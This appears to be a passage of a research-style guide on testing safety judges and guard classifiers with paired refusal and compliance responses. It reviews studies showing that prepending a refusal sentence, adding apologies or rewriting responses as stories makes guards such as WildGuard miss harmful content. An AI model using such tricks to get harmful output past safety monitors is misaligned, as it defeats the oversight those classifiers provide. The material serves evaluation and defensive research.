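When different models write the two sides of a pair, the sides also differ in the models' ordinary writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 96.3%, and still 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words. Shuffling the words of each response hardly lowered the accuracy, so the vocabulary carries much of the signal.

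Responses from two versions of one model can still be easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the chat version with 96.8% accuracy. An abliterated model should be closer to its original than a base model is to its chat version, but they didn't test one. Sampling methods were much harder to distinguish. When one Llama model wrote responses using different methods, the classifier told any two methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

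Accuracy in identifying the source model stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased the responses, so RM-Bench's rewritten answers may still show which model wrote the original. Newer models can be identified too. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that forty one-word answers are enough to tell which of 94 models gave them 92.5% of the time.

A specially trained classifier can find these habits, but that doesn't prove that a judge uses them. The risk is greater for a model trained on the pairs. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to safety prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier separated the two sides with almost no overlap. After training on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 56% of test requests.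 When the model wrote both sides and a reward model picked the best and worst answers, the figure was 16%.

Part of that gap probably comes from the reward model's choices. When the same reward model picked from the answers of eleven models, Llama's figure was 30%, so comparing 30% with 16% is fairer. Each percentage is based on only 100 responses.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue by matching the two sides on average length, removing stray formatting and matching relevance to the prompt. None of these helped much. The harmful rate was 51% with no changes, 49% with length matched, 60% with stray formatting removed and 53% with relevance matched. They conclude that subtler differences were responsible.

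Another possible explanation is that the models learnt to prefer harmful text. These three tests took their preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, where "chosen" means only the safer of two answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check that dataset and found that 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. This wouldn't explain the poor results with GPT-4o's answers, but it weakens the evidence that matching for length doesn't work.

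The same audit found that 87.2% of the "rejected" answers in HH-RLHF, another widely used preference dataset, were safe. Annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Anyone who borrowed pairs from either dataset and relabelled "chosen" as "refusal" and "rejected" as "compliance" would be measuring something other than compliance.

### A refusal sentence added to a harmful answer

Guard models provide direct evidence of a shortcut, which is to treat refusals as safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) first examined the training data. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, none labelled "harmful", and 8,341 compliant responses labelled "harmful". A classifier that called every refusal safe and everything else harmful would therefore match 89% of the labels without assessing harm. The same rule would match 93%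 in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner guard models, where only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

Even if all these labels are correct, a model trained on them can learn the wrong distinction, because the data lacks responses that refuse and then help anyway, such as "I can't help with this" followed by the complete sick note the user asked for.

To test whether guards had learnt the shortcut, the researchers inserted one sentence into responses already labelled harmful. They changed nothing else, so the harmful content was still there. Three of the inserted sentences were refusals, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." Three others, used for comparison, were not: one introduces the requested information, one mentions safety considerations, and one states that Paris is the capital of France. If guards made errors only because a sentence had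 been added, the comparison sentences would cause as many errors as the refusals.

The test covered nine guards and three datasets: WildGuardTest (282 harmful responses), Aegis2 Test (394) and BeaverTails (1,733). The researchers counted a response as lost if the guard had flagged it and at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict to "unharmful". The table shows the results for sentences placed at the start of WildGuardTest responses, as percentages of all harmful responses.

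| Guard | Caught originally | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
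| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The apologetic sentence quoted above was enough by itself to make WildGuard miss more than half of the harmful responses it had previously caught. On the other datasets, the loss was 54.8% for Aegis2 Test and 45.2% for BeaverTails. Moving the refusal to the end of the response didn't solve the problem, and it raised the loss on Aegis2 Test to 59.4%.

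More complete refusal phrases changed more of WildGuard's verdicts. On harmful responses in WildGuardTest, "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, "I cannot fulfill" changed 10.0%, and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to the meaning of the refusal rather than to a single keyword.

A refusal sentence can make a guard stop calling a response harmful without changing the guard's verdict on whether the response complied. WildGuard gives separate verdicts on harm and refusal. When a refusal sentence changed its harm verdict, its refusal verdict also changed in 61.6% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 18.6%.

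Feng and colleagues link the shortcut to the training data. The guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train were among the worst affected, while refusals reduced the performance of the two Nemotron guards, which were trained on Aegis2 data, barely more than neutral sentences did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that explain harms, suggest alternatives or redirect the conversation, as well as refusing directly. The comparison fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the guards also differ in size, underlying model and training method. Retraining WildGuard with some responses that refuse and then comply would test the explanation directly.

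The researchers instead repaired the existing guards by switching off a small share of their internal components, chosen using up to 300 examples of the shortcut per guard. WildGuard's loss on WildGuardTest fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, and its F1 score for harmful responses hardly changed. The average loss across the seven repaired guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked on BeaverTails, which they had not used to choose the components, but nobody knows whether it helps with cues other than refusals.

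### Apologies and style

General models prompted to act as judges have similar problems. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven of them on 2,303 pairs of responses in which three people had judged which response was safer. It then tested five changes that shouldn't affect safety: adding an apology, citing a fake authority, ending with an offer of further help, rewording a response to make it longer, and swapping the order of the two responses.

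In one test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. When the copy included an added apology, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 83 with GPT-4o and 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. These judges would probably rate the sick note as safer if it began with an apology for being unable to write one. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

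The effects were smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and reordering the responses changed it by up to 29. Longer wording changed it by less than 2.5 points. A difference in length may therefore mislead this kind of judge less than a difference in tone, although the result covers only rewording that preserved the meaning.

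Agreement with people didn't reveal which judges had these biases. The larger models generally agreed with the annotators more often, but one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had the strongest preference for apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge that has learnt to look for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Combining three judges with opposite biases reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

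The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle apologies better. The test is easy to repeat because it needs only existing responses and a fixed sentence.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of whole responses instead. They took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hadn't made the content safer.

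Four safety classifiers were less consistent. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 4% to 2%. With 50 harmful responses, WildGuard's increase is five extra misses and could be partly chance, but HarmBench's is twelve. Formatting the responses as bulleted lists made little difference to any of the classifiers.

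Accuracy alone would have hidden much of the stories' effect. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on them fell by only 8 points because it also raised fewer false alarms, which partly offset the additional harmful responses it missed. The researchers then altered responses deliberately to deceive the classifiers, and one change made WildGuard miss every harmful response. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust to these attacks, although the stories had affected it most. A builder therefore can't assume that results for one kind of change apply to others.

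### Models that answer in part

Pairs that are free of shortcuts can still be unlike anything a current model writes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes a change in how OpenAI trains models to handle risky requests, which it used for GPT-5. The model gives one of three kinds of reply instead of either complying or refusing. It answers harmless requests directly. It gives general, non-operational guidance where the details would be risky, and declines with an explanation and alternatives where even general guidance would be unsafe.

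The reward during training is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A complete answer that breaks the safety policy might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that leaves out the risky details but helps with the rest might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The formula therefore pushes the model away from both answers in a typical response pair.

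To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and rated the helpfulness of safe replies on a four-point scale: 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or a concrete alternative, and 4 for a full answer. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness rating by more than a point, while safety stayed about the same.

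The higher average shows that bare refusals had become less typical, but not how many replies were partial answers, since a move from bare refusals to safety advice would also raise it. OpenAI assessed its own method with its own automatic graders, but outside reviewers reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

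On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of the unsafe replies from o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. An evaluator testing a model like GPT-5 has to detect replies that give slightly too much detail, whereas the compliant side of most response pairs is an uncensored model's attempt at a full answer.

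Suppose a new model refuses 60% of risky requests, answers 35% in part and answers 5% in full. One judge counts partial answers as refusals, and another counts them as compliance. Both get a perfect score on pairs of full answers and flat refusals, so an evaluator can't tell from those pairs that the judges differ. On the new model, the first judge reports 5% compliance and the second reports 40%.

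### What clean extremes are good for

Keeping the extremes is reasonable, partly because their labels are the easiest to get right. When a judge fails on a full letter or a flat refusal, the judge is probably at fault. The HarmBench classifier's results on HarmMetric Eval showed such failures. A small set of clear pairs can also expose practical mistakes, such as a program that reverses the labels or a judge that returns nothing. Running the same set every month would show whether a provider had changed the model behind a judge.

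Clear pairs can also help calibrate a scoring scale. If a judge gives full letters about 0.9 and refusals about 0.1, an evaluator knows roughly what scores at each end mean, but not where partial answers fall or where to put the cut-off. Error rates measured on clear pairs can also mislead when used to correct a compliance rate, as the previous section explained.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence against relying on extreme pairs for training. The models that resisted attacks best had learnt from pairs that a linear classifier could separate moderately well, rather than almost perfectly or barely at all. They trained chat models and did not test judges, so their result supports adding harder examples to a guard's training data more than it supports removing clear pairs from a test.

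### Checks on length and opening words

A dataset builder can start by training one classifier on only the length of each response and another on only its first five words. Both responses to a prompt should go in the same set, either training or test. A useful measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen compliant response higher than a randomly chosen refusal. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

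A high AUC shows that a judge could pass the test using that feature, but not that any judge does. It is not always a defect, since real refusals are often short and start with "I'm sorry". The builder can run the same classifiers on ordinary responses from current models. If opening words predict the label much better in the pairs than in those responses, the pairs are an easier test than real use. A low AUC rules out only the tested feature as a shortcut, and both classifiers would miss a cue in the last sentence.

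The builder can also report the judge's accuracy on the responses that the simple classifier gets wrong. In the earlier example with unequal length limits, the length rule mislabelled 30 of 200 responses. A judge that relied on length would also mislabel those 30, while one that recognised compliance should be about as accurate on them as on the rest.

### Telling the writers apart

Another check is to train a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. If one model wrote all the refusals and another wrote all the compliant answers, the classifier could succeed by recognising refusals. It is better to train and test it on both models' answers to several hundred harmless requests that neither refuses.

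An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier can't distinguish the writers on this material, but a stronger one might. When Sun and colleagues used text models to tell four base models apart, an older text model was right 69.8% of the time and a newer one 87.3%. Small test sets add uncertainty. With 100 responses from each writer, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5, so results between 0.42 and 0.58 are compatible with no difference. The two models might also write alike on harmless subjects and differently on harmful ones.

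An AUC near 1 is the more likely result for two unrelated models. It shows that the judge could use the writer's style as a cue, so the builder has to test whether it does. One way is to have both models write both kinds of answer, as described earlier. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model refuses, the builder can tolerate a high AUC.

### Moving refusal phrases

Feng and colleagues' method works on any set of pairs. The builder adds a refusal sentence to each compliant answer and a neutral sentence to a copy of it, then compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions. It is also useful to do the reverse, by putting "Sure, here is your note" before a refusal or deleting the apology from one. The deletion test has to exclude refusals that contain only an apology. It also helps to check a sample of the altered responses, because the change may have made the original label wrong.

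The two responses in a pair differ only in the inserted sentence, so if a refusal changes the judge's verdict and neutral sentences don't, that is good evidence that the judge relies on refusal phrases. The practical effect depends on how often models start harmful answers with a refusal. If 5% of a model's harmful answers start that way, and the judge stops detecting 38% of those, its overall detection rate falls by about two percentage points. If half of the harmful answers start that way, as might happen with some jailbreaks, it falls by 19. A judge that passes has been tested only on the inserted sentences, and could still react to a change of tone.

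### Unfamiliar models and partial answers

Testing the judge on responses from models outside the dataset shows whether its accuracy depends on which models wrote the responses. The new models should come from different families, because related models write alike. They should answer the same prompts, and people should label the responses. A fall in accuracy could mean that the judge had relied on style, but it could also mean that the new responses are harder to classify. Comparing the judge's accuracy on old and new models using only flat refusals and full answers, which are easy to classify, would help separate these explanations. If accuracy holds, that is evidence that the judge works on models similar to the new ones, but not that it will work on future models trained differently.

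Partial answers are the most useful addition, and at least some should come from models with safe-completion training, because an uncensored model told to answer partially may write something quite different. Before collecting labels, the builder has to define compliance, for example by deciding whether a list of what sick notes usually contain is substantial help. The results then show how the judge classifies each answer under that definition, but they can't show that the definition is right.

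A judge may also ignore the builder's definition of compliance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. Full letters and flat refusals can't reveal this problem, because almost any definition gives them the same labels. A builder can test for it by having the judge label the partial answers twice, once under a strict definition of compliance and once under a lenient one. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge isn't applying the builder's definition, and its compliance rate for a model that often gives partial answers will be hard to interpret.
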